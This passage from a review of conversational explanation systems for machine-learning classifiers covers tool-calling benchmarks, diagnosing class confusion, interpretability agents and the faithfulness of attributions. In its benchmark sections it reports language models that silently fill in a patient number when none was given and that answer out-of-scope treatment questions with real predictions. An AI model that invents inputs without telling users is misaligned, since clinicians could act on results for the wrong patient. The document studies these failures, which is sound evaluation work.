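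On 119 test questions, the best model translated 88.2% exactly right with this method and 67.2% with guided decoding. Wang and colleagues suggest that guided decoding did worse because software chose the examples in its prompt by their similarity to the question, and sometimes none showed the operation the user needed. Showing every operation avoids this problem, as does tool calling when the model receives all the function specifications at once.

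For the largest model on CoXQL, by contrast, the two-step method performed best only when software checked its output. Both results support showing the model all its options and checking its output with ordinary software.

*KnowThyself*, by Prasai, Du and colleagues (2025), again does not let the language model choose the tool. The language model rewords the user's request, and a separate program picks the tool whose description is most similar to the reworded request. This system, too, explains language models. Its tools show, for example, which earlier words a model draws on at each point in a sentence.

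KnowThyself also handles missing information differently from SIMXAI. When a user asks how a model treats the word "she" but gives no sentence, the language model makes one up, about a woman named Maria who goes to the library. This is harmless when any sentence will do, but it would not be if the language model made up a patient. Prasai and colleagues give no accuracy figures.

### A plan that the user can edit

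Some questions need several tools in a particular order. ECHO, which Vanbrabant, Eerlings and colleagues (2025) built for models trained on tables, makes a plan before running any tools. It has general tools, such as one that searches the model's source code and one that writes and runs small programs on the data. It also automatically turns each function in the classifier's code into a tool, and a language model writes each tool's description.

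To plan its response, ECHO first uses a language model to label the message as a request for an action or for an explanation. For explanation requests, it adds a hint about which tools suit that type of explanation. Three copies of GPT-4o mini, with different amounts of randomness, then each generate a proposed sequence of tools, with reasons for it. A further call to the model merges the three proposals into one plan.

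The user sees this plan as a list and can add, remove or reorder the tools before running it. If the plan includes a prediction, they can also check the input values and fill in any that are missing. If a tool fails, ECHO runs it again using the error message as a guide, up to a set number of times.

One case study in the paper shows why Vanbrabant and colleagues didn't rely on a single planner. A user asked why a decision tree predicted that a man named Bob was at risk of heart disease. All three planners gave plausible reasons for their plans, but only one plan would have led to a correct answer. That plan used a tool that reads the tree's structure, and the merged plan kept that tool.

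A good plan could still produce an incomplete answer. When the user asked how the prediction could improve, ECHO read the tree and listed several factors. It missed that raising the person's blood pressure to 110 would flip the prediction, although the tree showed this. The flip appeared only when the user asked about that change directly.

Vanbrabant and colleagues acknowledge that a correct plan can lead to a wrong answer, and propose that the user rerun the system until the answer is satisfactory. Nguyen and colleagues object that users will be satisfied with any plausible answer, whether or not it describes the classifier. This objection is strong against judging answers by how they sound, but weaker against editing the plan, because someone who knows the tools can notice that none of the tools in it examines the classifier. But a loan applicant can't be expected to know the tools, and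 a large part of the case for conversational explanation was that she wouldn't have to.

No one edited the plans in the three case studies, so the studies don't show whether human editing makes plans better or worse. Vanbrabant and colleagues describe successes and failures without counting them.

### Twenty functions, for a building and for a clinic

The Explainability Assistant has no planning stage, but its language model can request several functions at once. In *Explainability Assistant*, Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues (2026) first describe it for a model that forecasts an office building's electricity use from indoor and outdoor temperature and earlier consumption. This model predicts a quantity instead of a category, but the assistant uses familiar tools: SHAP, counterfactuals and what-if queries.

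The catalogue has twenty functions. In one test example, the user has asked to see the data and then case 38, and now asks, "What is the prediction and how to change it?" The correct response contains two calls:

```
predict_one(id=38)
cfes_one(id=38)
```

The first returns the forecast and the second searches for counterfactuals. Neither question includes the case number, so the model has to take it from the conversation.

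Krjutškov and colleagues measured how often four inexpensive models made exactly the right tool calls. They wrote 20 test questions by hand, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each generate 80 more, and corrected the generated questions. They then added the same 20 handwritten questions to each generated batch to make two sets of 100.

| Model | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 93% |
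| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88% | 91% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 78% | 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 74% | 79% |

Krjutškov and colleagues compare the 94% with TalkToModel's best score of 76.8%. This comparison is weak evidence about tool calling itself, because the questions, data and language models all differed. Two of their four models scored about the same as TalkToModel's fine-tuned translator. They credit the improvement partly to better language models.

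*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) describes a version of the Assistant adapted to a classifier of heart disease. Its developers changed the configuration files but not the main program. The classifier is a decision tree built on records from a clinic in Cleveland, with 13 features per patient. The twenty functions include the three explanation methods. The others retrieve a patient's record, compute performance measures, find misclassified cases, summarise the data and the model, and count the patients in certain groups. The specifications also define the dataset's abbreviations, such as `ca` for the number of major blood vessels visible in an X-ray examination.

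In each turn, the language model writes a list of function calls and a short description of what it is about to do. The software shows the user the calls, the description and the results, but the model never receives the results. If the software looks up patient 24 when the user meant patient 42, she can see the wrong number in the call.

The Assistant's model has to write all its calls before any of them runs, so it can't pass the result of one call to the next. To explain the prediction for the patient with the highest risk, it would need a function made for that purpose. In one of ECHO's case studies, by contrast, a user wanted to change the rating of the film *Inception*, but the rating tool identified films only by number, so ECHO first looked up the film's number and then passed it to the tool.

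### A benchmark with questions that need no tool

To choose a language model for the heart-disease version, Barbu and colleagues built a benchmark of 343 turns, where a turn is one user message with the conversation before it. The benchmark covers all twenty functions and ten kinds of situation. Some turns are direct requests. In others, the user refers back to an earlier patient, switches to a new one, uses another name for a feature or asks for several things at once. In 97 turns, the model should not call a function because the user has left out necessary information, contradicted something said earlier, asked for something the Assistant can't do, or written a message that needs no computation.

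The researchers wrote the first examples by hand, and Claude Opus 4.7 produced more in the same style. GPT-5.5 screened the new examples before the researchers reviewed and corrected them. The researchers tested neither model, because a benchmark based on a model's own choices could favour that model.

The main measure, joint goal accuracy, is the share of turns in which the model chose the right functions and gave them the right arguments. A turn that needs no function counts as correct only if the model calls none. The scoring ignores differences in form, such as two names for the same feature. No-call accuracy is the share of correct responses among the 97 turns that need no function. The table gives both measures and the score on the other 246 turns, which is calculated from Barbu and colleagues' results for each situation.

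| Model | All 343 turns | 246 turns that need a function | 97 turns that need none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, mixture of experts | 89.8% | 89.0% | 91.8% |
| Gemma 4, dense | 89.5% | 95.1% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 86.9% | 94.7% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82.8% | 87.4% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.0% | 83.3% | 68.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 72.0% | 73.2% | 69.1% |

One version of Gemma 4 is a mixture of experts, which uses only part of its network for each word, and the other is a dense model, which uses all of it. Their overall scores are nearly the same, but they make different mistakes. The dense version rarely goes wrong when a request requires computation, but it calls a function in about a quarter of the turns where it shouldn't call one. The mixture of experts makes that mistake much less often, but it more often fails to act on a valid request. When the user had already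 named the patient and expected the model to remember, the mixture of experts was right in 27 of 38 turns, compared with 36 for the dense version.

When the models chose the right functions, they nearly always got the arguments right too. For all six models, the share of turns with the right functions was at most 1.2 percentage points higher than the share with the right functions and arguments. This makes it somewhat less worrying that SIMXAI's scores ignore arguments, although SIMXAI uses a different model and different functions.

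One reason for the small gap is that some mistakes about arguments count as unnecessary calls. If a user asks for "the prediction" without having mentioned a patient, the model should ask which one. GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash sometimes filled in patient 0 or patient 1 instead, without telling the user. GPT-5.4 mini handled only half of the 34 turns with missing information correctly. Filling in a patient is probably the most dangerous failure in the benchmark, because the tools still run normally and return a real prediction and real SHAP values for the wrong patient. The list of calls would show the mistake, but only users who check it would notice.

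The models did worst on contradictory conversations. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was right in 2 of 15 such turns and the dense Gemma in 3, while the mixture of experts was right in 13. The first two usually acted on the most plausible reading of the request, but a clinician who has mixed up two patients needs the system to ask for clarification.

The models also made mistakes on requests outside the Assistant's scope. A user might ask how to treat a patient, what the patient's prospects are or whether to refer them to a specialist. The classifier only predicts whether heart disease is present, and none of the twenty functions can answer such questions. Several models still responded with a series of calls for the patient's prediction and explanations. The results would be true, but a user could easily mistake them for medical advice. The mixture of experts consistently declined and offered what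 the Assistant could do instead. On all requests that the functions didn't support, it was right in 23 of 25 turns, while Gemini and Kimi K2.5 were each right in 16.

When a model calls no function, the user sees only its written reply, so Barbu and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.7 grade those replies. Good replies asked for the missing detail or explained why the request was impossible, while a common weak reply only listed the available functions. On a scale from 0 to 1, with unnecessary calls counted as 0, the mixture of experts scored 0.94 and the others scored between 0.73 and 0.80.

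No model called nonexistent functions in more than 2% of turns, and Gemini and the dense Gemma never did. Losing a grammar's guarantee against such calls therefore did little harm here. Unnecessary calls to real functions were a much bigger problem, and a grammar would not have prevented them.

Barbu and colleagues recommend the mixture of experts, which also had a median response time of two seconds. For their user study, however, they used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the model that made the most unnecessary calls, because it was easier to run reliably in their existing system.

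### Would stronger models choose better?

The benchmark covers one catalogue and one dataset. Most of the models tested are small and cheap, and none was among the strongest available in late 2026, so the benchmark scores don't show the limit of what tool calling can do. SIMXAI's results come from a single 8-billion-parameter model.

General tests of tool calling give some idea of what to expect from other models. *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a report from November 2026, found the same split between calling and holding back in three small models. Mistral 7B produced correct calls in 54.5% of cases and Llama 3.1 8B in 55.5%. When no function fitted the request, Qwen3 8B rightly called none in 91.5% of cases, Llama in 79% and Mistral in 46%, so a developer who compared only correct calls would miss Llama's advantage over Mistral.

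The same report shows how a test of whether models avoid unnecessary tool calls can mislead. Another model wrote its calls in a format that the scoring software couldn't read. The software treated these calls as invalid and credited the model with making no call, so the model appeared to avoid unnecessary calls 97.5% of the time. A high score on this test means little unless the model also makes correct calls when it should.

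*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compared two ways for larger models to call functions, testing 14 models including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. Usually, the model fills in a structured form for each call. The alternative is to write a short program that calls the functions, which is closer to TalkToModel's nested operations. Eleven of the models did at least as well with programs, and two versions of GPT-5.6 gained 10.6 percentage points each. But when a request required several independent calls at once, programs lowered accuracy by 14.1 points on average, mostly because three models failed consistently.

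A question such as "What is the prediction and how to change it?" requires two calls, one for each part. Programs are a more natural fit for questions about groups, where one operation works on the result of another. The right format for an explanation system may therefore depend on which questions its users ask most, and even with a strong model, a developer would have to test both formats on the system's own functions.

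## How can a conversation explain why a classifier confuses two classes?

Confusion between two classes is a pattern across many cases, so an explanation of one prediction can't account for it. To find out why a classifier keeps mistaking one class for another, a user needs tools that count the errors, retrieve the misclassified cases and compare them with others.

A conversation suits an investigation of why a classifier confuses two classes, because each question depends on the answer to the one before. Feldhus and colleagues concluded from their user study of InterroLang that a single explanation is usually not enough.

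### Finding the confusion

Suppose the bank replaces its two-label loan classifier with one that has three labels: "approve", "refuse" and "review", which means a loan officer takes a closer look. The bank tests the classifier on 1,000 past applications whose correct labels it knows. In the confusion matrix for this test, each row is a true label and each column is a predicted label. The counts are invented.

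| True class | Labelled "approve" | Labelled "review" | Labelled "refuse" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 510 | 70 | 20 | 600 |
| Review | 30 | 110 | 60 | 200 |
| Refuse | 5 | 25 | 170 | 200 |

The diagonal holds the 790 correct labels. If an adviser at the bank asks which two classes the classifier mixes up most, there are two defensible answers. The largest count off the diagonal is the 70 applications that the classifier sent to review but should have approved, which are only 12% of the "approve" class. The classifier also refused 60 applications that it should have sent to review, and these are 30% of the "review" class. Because "the largest confusion" could mean the largest count or the largest percentage, the system should give the measure as well as the number.

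The second confusion also runs mostly in one direction. The classifier refused 60 "review" applications but sent only 25 "refuse" applications to review, although the two classes are the same size. It seems to lean towards refusal, since the errors would probably be more balanced if the features simply didn't separate the classes.

The adviser then asks to see the 60 applications. To find them, the software only has to filter on the true class and the predicted label. It should also keep the 110 "review" applications that the classifier got right, for comparison in the next step.

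TalkToModel can list and count misclassified cases. In their user study, Slack and colleagues asked each participant two questions about such cases, for example how many people the model had wrongly predicted to be free of diabetes. They did not ask what the errors had in common or what had caused them, so the study did not test whether TalkToModel helps people explain why a classifier confuses two classes.

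### What the errors share

Suppose 45 of the 60 wrongly refused applicants are self-employed. Whether self-employment helps explain these errors depends on how many of all 200 "review" applicants are self-employed.

| Self-employed among the 200 | Self-employed and refused | Others refused |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 45 of 80 (56%) | 15 of 120 (12.5%) |
| 150 | 45 of 150 (30%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |

In the first row, the classifier misclassifies self-employed applicants far more often than others. In the second, its error rate is the same for everyone, and most of the errors involve self-employed applicants only because most applicants are self-employed. Someone who looks only at the 60 errors can't tell these situations apart.

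TalkToModel's `mistakes` operation avoids this trap by using both right and wrong predictions. It trains a shallow decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the features, to predict where the classifier errs. Each path through the tree then becomes a rule. In one conversation, the user asked what types of patients over 30 the diabetes model typically got wrong, and the reply contained three rules:

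- With a BMI above 26.95, glucose of at most 125 and a limit on the score for family history, the model was wrong on 62.3% of 53 patients.
- With a BMI above 26.95, glucose above 125 and an age above 57.5, it was wrong on 62.5% of 8 patients.
- With a BMI of at most 26.95 and glucose above 180.5, it was wrong on 100% of 2 patients.

The 100% error rate is the most striking figure, but it is the weakest evidence because it comes from only two patients. If the model's true error rate in that region were only 30%, it would still misclassify both patients 9% of the time. A standard 95% confidence interval for two errors in two cases runs from 16% to 100%. For 33 errors in 53 cases, it runs from about 48% to 75%, which is still wide but suggests a real weakness.

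Even these intervals are too generous, because they are valid only for a region picked in advance. The tree-fitting algorithm tried many splits and kept those that best separated errors from correct predictions, and such a search will find some small groups where errors are common only by chance. The bank or the clinic should therefore check a rule on cases that were not used to fit the tree.

The rules also group a diabetes model's false negatives and false positives together as mistakes, so a rule may describe a mixture of two unrelated confusions. To study one of them, the user would first have to restrict the data to a single true class.

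People make the same sort of mistake when they look for a pattern themselves. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 15 computer science students and a model that detects objects in photographs. Each student saw 12 groups of up to 20 images, with the model's failures marked, and described where the model did badly. Most of the groups came from two slice discovery algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, which look for sets of similar images with many errors. The rest were random samples of errors.

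Johnson and colleagues then collected new images that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object. They found enough images to check 136 descriptions, and 70 (51%) were correct. The rate was 73% for Domino's groups, 49% for PlaneSpot's and 35% for the random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant.

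Descriptions that fitted the images well were no more likely to be correct. Among descriptions of the algorithms' groups that matched at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% overall. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the algorithms select images with many errors. A group might therefore contain the few snowy street scenes on which the model failed and leave out the many on which it succeeded. For 30% of the algorithms' groups, the three students who saw the group all gave different descriptions.

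This study used static grids of images, and the errors were objects the model had missed, not objects it had mistaken for something else. Still, the study provides reasonable support for allowing follow-up questions. Several students wanted to see the model's results on more images, and one wanted to retrieve other images to check a description. Johnson and colleagues recommend tools that let people test their ideas immediately and that look for counterexamples. In a conversation, the adviser could ask for self-employed applicants whom the classifier correctly sent to review.

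Text has no columns to split on, so it helps to retrieve the training examples most similar to a misclassified one. Suppose a classifier for customer messages keeps labelling complaints as questions. If the nearest training examples are complaints mislabelled as questions, those labels are probably the cause. If they are real questions that share only a polite opening with the complaint, the classifier may be relying on the opening. If no training example is similar, the classifier may never have learned to recognise that kind of complaint.

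These are leads, because similar wording doesn't show that an example influenced the classifier. To find out, a developer would have to correct or remove the examples, retrain the classifier and see whether the confusion shrinks. A person can also help group the errors. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method, tried on classifiers of toxic text, in which a person confirms whether selected cases belong to a suspected group of errors.

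### Asking why the right class lost

The adviser now suspects that self-employment causes the confusion, and can look at single cases again. She wants to know why the classifier refused this applicant *instead of sending him to review*, not just why it refused him. A question that names the alternative is called contrastive.

The difference matters once there are three or more classes. Suppose the classifier gives the applicant a probability of 0.55 for "refuse" and 0.35 for "review", while the averages over all applicants are 0.25 and 0.20. These invented SHAP values account for the increases:

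| Feature | Effect on "refuse" | Effect on "review" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment | +0.15 | +0.15 | 0 |
| Self-employed | +0.15 | −0.05 | +0.20 |
| Income | 0 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Total | +0.30 | +0.15 | +0.15 |

If she asks only about the refusal, the late payment and self-employment tie for first place. But the late payment raised both probabilities equally, at the expense of "approve", so it did nothing to favour refusal over review. The last column isolates what did. Subtracting is legitimate because Shapley values are additive: for each feature $i$,

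$$\phi_i(f_{\text{refuse}} - f_{\text{review}}) = \phi_i(f_{\text{refuse}}) - \phi_i(f_{\text{review}}).$$

TalkToModel doesn't subtract one class's feature importances from the other's. In this example, its importances for the losing class would rank the late payment first, even though that is the only feature in the table that is irrelevant to the choice between the two classes. The omission makes no difference when a classifier has only two classes, because anything that raises one probability lowers the other by the same amount. Slack and colleagues tested the system on three datasets, all with two classes. A developer who applies the design to a classifier with more classes would need to add the subtraction.

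One applicant may be unusual, so the software should repeat the calculation for all 60 and report how often self-employment has the largest difference. Even then, SHAP values can't show whether changing the feature would change the labels.

### Changing the suspected cause

The adviser can test her suspicion with a what-if query on the whole group. The software changes "self-employed" to "employed" in all 60 rows, keeps everything else the same and runs the classifier again. If 42 of the 60 labels switch to "review", the classifier's use of that feature caused most of these errors. If only 4 switch, most of the errors came from something associated with self-employment, perhaps shorter credit histories.

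Two further checks make the test more convincing. The software can change a different feature in the same rows to see whether almost any change would flip the labels. It can also take the "review" cases that the classifier got right, change employed applicants to self-employed, and see whether the same error appears.

A successful test doesn't explain why the classifier learned to use the feature. The reason may be in the training data, for example if the bank's staff used to refuse self-employed people whom they should have reviewed. The test also doesn't show that self-employment makes anyone less likely to repay. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026), which tests classifiers of combined images and text by editing their inputs, similarly warns that the results describe the model and not causal effects in the data. Most of its evidence comes from classifiers in which the researchers had planted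 a shortcut, a misleading clue that makes the right label easy to guess.

### Agents that edit images

*VISLIX* (2025) describes a visual tool in which language models write an explanation for a group of errors. A model that can process images answers questions about each image in the group, such as what the weather is like or whether something blocks the view, and GPT-3.5 combines the answers into a summary of what the errors look like. A photograph has no column to change, as a table does, so to find out whether dim light caused the errors, someone has to brighten the same scene and see what the classifier does.

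*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) presents MAIA, a system developed at MIT that automates this kind of experiment. MAIA is an agent, a language model that decides which tools to run next. It uses GPT-4V, which can process images, to write short programs that retrieve, generate or edit images and then measure how the network under study responds. It was built mainly to describe single neurons, the small units inside a network, but one of its tests concerned a confusion.

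In that test, an image classifier had learned four dog breeds from pictures in which each breed tended to appear against its own type of background. When the backgrounds changed, its accuracy was 73.1%. MAIA examined 50 neurons near the classifier's output and found 22 that responded to one breed whatever the background. Rott Shaham and colleagues retrained the final step of the classifier on only those 22, and accuracy rose to 83.7%. Retraining on 22 neurons chosen by a standard statistical method gave 75.7%. The errors fell when the suspected cause was removed, which is much stronger evidence for that cause than a description of what the errors share.

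MAIA also drew conclusions too early. In one case, it generated an underwater image that activated a neuron more strongly than any of the real images had, then described the neuron too specifically without testing anything else. Its editing tool sometimes removed the wrong object or changed too much of the picture. Rott Shaham and colleagues concluded that MAIA needed human supervision.

SAIA, a successor to MAIA, adds a check on the agent's own conclusions. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*. It receives a classifier and one class, such as "teddy bear", and looks for features of an image that raise or lower the score for that class even though the object is present. Its language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, has tools to:

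- get the classifier's score for any image
- retrieve the real images with the highest scores
- generate an image from a description
- edit an image, for example to change the season or the colour of a suit
- describe images or summarise what they have in common
- display results for later use

In one example, SAIA concluded that the classifier gives teddy bears higher scores in educational settings. To test a conclusion like this, a separate copy of the language model describes ten images that should score high if it is true and ten that should score low. An image generator produces the images, and the classifier scores them. If the average scores of the two sets are too close, SAIA receives the results and starts a new round of experiments. In the teddy bear example, pictures of a child playing with the bear scored highest, so SAIA narrowed its hypothesis. SAIA runs at most ten rounds and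 usually stops after two to four.

Li and colleagues needed classifiers with known weaknesses, so they built 130, with 18 types of dependence. Each combines two existing models. In a bird detector that depends on beaches, for example, one model detects birds and the other detects beaches, and the software lowers the score if there is a bird but no beach. Some of the dependences contradict stereotypes, such as a tie detector that favours women.

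SAIA's conclusions predicted the classifiers' scores better than those of a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and language model. They also did better than the best of ten such agents, so the improvement didn't come only from having more attempts. But this measure closely resembles the check that SAIA uses to revise its conclusions, which gives it an advantage. The difference was smaller in a more independent comparison, where GPT-4 judged which of two descriptions was closer to the true dependence. For strong dependences, it chose SAIA's description over each alternative about 60% of the time, and 50% would mean no difference.

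Ten further classifiers each depended on two attributes. When both had to be present, SAIA found both in four cases out of five, and the MAIA-style agent found both in none. When either was enough, SAIA found both in one case out of five. One of these classifiers favoured benches that were wooden or on a beach, but SAIA concluded that it favoured traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings. Park benches are often wooden, so SAIA had probably mistaken a correlated feature for the cause, even though it could run experiments.

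SAIA also examined two widely used models and concluded that CLIP, which matches images with text, relies on classrooms to recognise teachers, and that the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Li and colleagues then checked these findings on real photographs. YOLOv8's average score for pedestrians was 0.49 with a crosswalk and 0.07 without one, a larger gap than on generated images. For CLIP and teachers, the gap shrank from 0.05 on generated images to 0.02 on real ones. Real photographs with and without a crosswalk also differ in other ways, such as how far away the people are, so this check is less controlled than editing an image.

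SAIA measures the score of a single class, so to explain a confusion, the agent would have to record the scores of both classes and check whether an edit changes which one is higher. Suppose a classifier labels foxes in gardens as dogs, and replacing the garden with woodland lowers the score for "dog" from 0.60 to 0.40 and the score for "fox" from 0.30 to 0.20. The classifier still chooses "dog", so the garden doesn't account for the error. An agent that measured only the "dog" score could wrongly conclude that it does.

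Later work has used similar methods for other purposes. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a MAIA agent to label visual concepts inside a network. *Differences That Matter* (2025) trains a model to write image edits and questions that cause failures in multimodal language models rather than classifiers.

### What nobody has tried with users

SAIA and MAIA run experiments and write a report rather than chat with users, and neither paper tests a conversation. Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA's written descriptions on crowdworkers, who used them to pick which of four sets of images would strongly activate a neuron. For one network, the workers were right 78.5% of the time with MAIA's descriptions and 85.5% with those of human experts. This shows that people can use the descriptions, but the workers couldn't ask MAIA questions.

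Such an agent's slowness makes it hard to use in a chat. According to Li and colleagues, each round of SAIA takes 10 to 20 minutes, and a full run of ten rounds costs about $3. Most of the practitioners whom Lakkaraju and colleagues interviewed wanted replies in real time. By contrast, all five steps of the adviser's inquiry could run within one conversation for a table of loan applicants.

As of late 2026, there seems to be no published user study in which people diagnosed a classifier's errors through conversation. The closest studies are of visual tools. In *ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2025), expert users evaluated a point-and-click program that shows where classes overlap inside an image network and can help find mislabelled images. *CLEAR* (2025) includes a user study of a visual display of recurring errors, but they are language models' errors, and part of the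 questionnaire measures participants' trust in the tool. A study like that of Johnson and colleagues, which checked people's conclusions against new data, would be more informative, but nobody appears to have repeated it with a system that lets people ask for counterexamples.

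## Does the answer say what the classifier actually did?

Even if a system understands an adviser's question, picks a suitable tool and runs it on the right applicant, its answer can be wrong in two ways. The reply might misreport the tool's output, for example by naming income as the main reason for the refusal when the tool returned a SHAP value of −0.20 for loan amount and −0.05 for income. Or the reply might report both values correctly when the classifier barely reacts to the loan amount, so the tool's output is itself misleading.

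A reply has response-to-tool faithfulness if it contains only what the tool returned. A tool's output has model faithfulness if it reflects how the classifier actually behaves. Nguyen and colleagues measured only response-to-tool faithfulness in SIMXAI, and they note that a reply can match the tool's output exactly even when that output is misleading. Checking model faithfulness also takes more work, because it requires running the classifier again rather than just comparing the reply with the output.

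### Why attribution methods disagree

LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all give each feature a score, but Slack and colleagues point out that the scores measure different things. A LIME score is the feature's weight in a local linear model. A SHAP score is the feature's share of the gap between this prediction and the average one. Integrated gradients calculates its scores from the model's gradients along a path from a baseline input to the case.

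With a linear classifier and independent features, SHAP gives income a score of zero for an applicant whose income is exactly average, while LIME gives it a large weight if a small raise would noticeably change the prediction for her. Both results are correct, but they suggest opposite answers to the question "did income matter?"

Other disagreements are errors, because both methods usually work from random samples. LIME's scores also depend on how close an altered copy must be to the original to count. A user who sees only one ranking can't tell whether another method would have disagreed, or why.

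### TalkToModel's selection rule

TalkToModel runs several attribution methods and keeps the one that does best in a test on the classifier. If a method has ranked the features correctly, then disturbing the features at the top of its list should change the prediction a lot. So the software adds a little random noise to chosen features, runs the classifier again and measures how far the probability moves. Slack and colleagues call the average movement the fudge score:

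$$\text{Fudge}(f, x, m) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|f(x) - f(x + \epsilon_n \odot m)\bigr|$$

Here $m$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks which features to disturb, $\epsilon_n$ is the $n$th draw of noise, and $\odot$ multiplies the two entry by entry, so the noise changes only the marked features. The software uses 10,000 draws. Adding noise makes no sense for a category such as type of housing, so for categorical columns the software swaps in a random value from the same column 30% of the time.

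To score a whole ranking, the software disturbs the top feature, then the top two, and so on up to the top $K$, and adds up the results:

$$\text{Faith} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{Fudge}(f, x, m_k)$$

where $m_k$ marks the $k$ features with the largest attributions, ignoring plus and minus signs. $K$ is half the number of features, rounded down. With four features (income, loan amount, loan term and age), $K$ is 2. The numbers below are invented.

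| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Top two features, in order | Income, loan amount | Loan term, income |
| Average change after disturbing the top one | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Average change after disturbing the top two | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Sum | 0.30 | 0.17 |

Method A scores higher, 0.30 to 0.17, so the user sees its ranking. The score depends on the order of the features as well as which ones are chosen, because the top feature is part of every term in the sum. Method B included income but ranked it second, behind a feature that hardly matters.

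The software chooses among five candidates: LIME with four different settings for how close a copy must be, and one version of SHAP. If two scores differ by less than 0.01, it picks the method whose ranking changes less when the input changes slightly.

### What the fudge score misses

This rule is sensible, and much better than leaving the choice to a user who has never heard of LIME, but the formula doesn't account for several things.

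The score ignores the direction of an effect. If a faulty method reversed the sign of every attribution, its score would not change, even though the applicant would now read that her high income had counted against her.

The noise is also small, with a standard deviation of 0.05, to keep the altered inputs close to the original case. (The same noise goes into every numeric column, so the columns need comparable scales.) Small noise suits a smooth classifier, but the diabetes model in Slack and colleagues' user study was a gradient-boosted tree, whose output changes only when a feature crosses a threshold. If the only income threshold is £30,000 and the applicant earns £40,000, slight noise will never push income across it, so income will get a fudge score of zero even if it's the reason for the approval.

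Features that can substitute for each other cause a similar problem. If the classifier approves anyone with a high income or a guarantor, altering only one of these doesn't change the decision for an applicant who has both.

The test also favours one meaning of "important", which is sensitivity to small changes. This is close to what LIME estimates, so LIME will tend to score higher even when SHAP's explanation is correct. For example, the applicant with average income gets a SHAP score of zero for income, but her prediction moves when the software slightly changes her income. The software also computes the test score separately for each case, so it could explain one applicant with LIME and the next with SHAP. A user who compared the two explanations would be comparing different quantities.

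Finally, the rule picks the ranking with the highest score but sets no minimum score. A ranking that scores 0.30 beats one that scores 0.17, but some other ranking might have scored 0.60. For a small table with eight features and $K = 4$, there are only 162 sets of one to four features, so the software could test them all and report how close the chosen ranking came to the best possible one. Slack and colleagues don't describe such a step.

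What-if queries and ICE curves avoid these problems because they report the classifier's own outputs.

### Templates, free text and hidden outputs

A correct output must still be put into words for the user. TalkToModel does this with templates, which are safe but make the conversation stiff. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues measured what users gain and lose when a language model writes the reply instead.

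The evaluation used 20 exchanges from an earlier study of loan and diabetes classifiers, where the system answered from templates. A model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, instructed to use only the information in its prompt, wrote a second answer to each question. Nine AI experts and eleven laypeople rated the answers from 1 to 5, though not everyone rated every exchange. Both groups found the language model's answers more useful, by 4.2 to 2.9 among experts and 3.9 to 2.5 among laypeople. Raters were told to count anything outside the given context as incorrect, so the correctness rating is close to response-to-tool faithfulness.

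| Correctness rating | Experts: template | Experts: language model | Laypeople: template | Laypeople: language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| SHAP | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |
| Counterfactuals | 4.49 | 3.68 | 3.17 | 3.77 |
| Similar cases | 4.60 | 4.20 | 3.17 | 3.80 |
| Background knowledge | 4.52 | 4.60 | 4.09 | 4.29 |

The SHAP rating was low because the language model sometimes got the direction of the effects wrong. To help lay users, the designers had flipped the axis of the SHAP chart so that positive bars always pointed towards the good outcome. The prompt explained this, but in those cases the model followed the usual convention instead. When the model only had to rephrase a passage of text, experts rated it as highly as the template.

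Only five of the 20 exchanges concerned SHAP, and the raters' agreement about correctness was barely above chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, experts scored 0.02 and laypeople 0.04, even after Feustel and colleagues kept only the three most consistent raters in each group. Experts agreed somewhat better about SHAP, at 0.30. The study is decent evidence that free text can distort a SHAP chart, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens.

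SIMXAI also lets a language model write the reply. Nguyen and colleagues wrote a correct function output by hand for each test question, gave it to the system and judged whether the output fully supported the reply. It did for 93.6% of replies about a sentiment classifier and 91.5% of replies about heart-rate prediction. They present these results as high, and for a single reply they are. But a conversation has many replies. If each has a 93% chance of being fully supported and the errors are independent, the chance that ten replies in a row are all supported is

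$$0.93^{10} \approx 0.48.$$

So about half of all ten-reply conversations would contain at least one unsupported statement. For nine in ten to contain none, about 99% of replies would have to be free of them. This estimate assumes that errors are independent, which they probably aren't. A model that misreads one type of output will tend to misread it again, so errors would cluster in fewer conversations, and more than 48% of conversations would have none. The score also counts a harmless embellishment and a reversed effect as the same failure. A larger model than SIMXAI's may well do better.

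Nguyen and colleagues also tried to automate the judging with a language model, which agreed with the human judgements about 90% of the time. A judge that approved every reply would have agreed 93.6% and 91.5% of the time. The important measure is how many of the bad replies the judge catches, which the agreement rate doesn't show.

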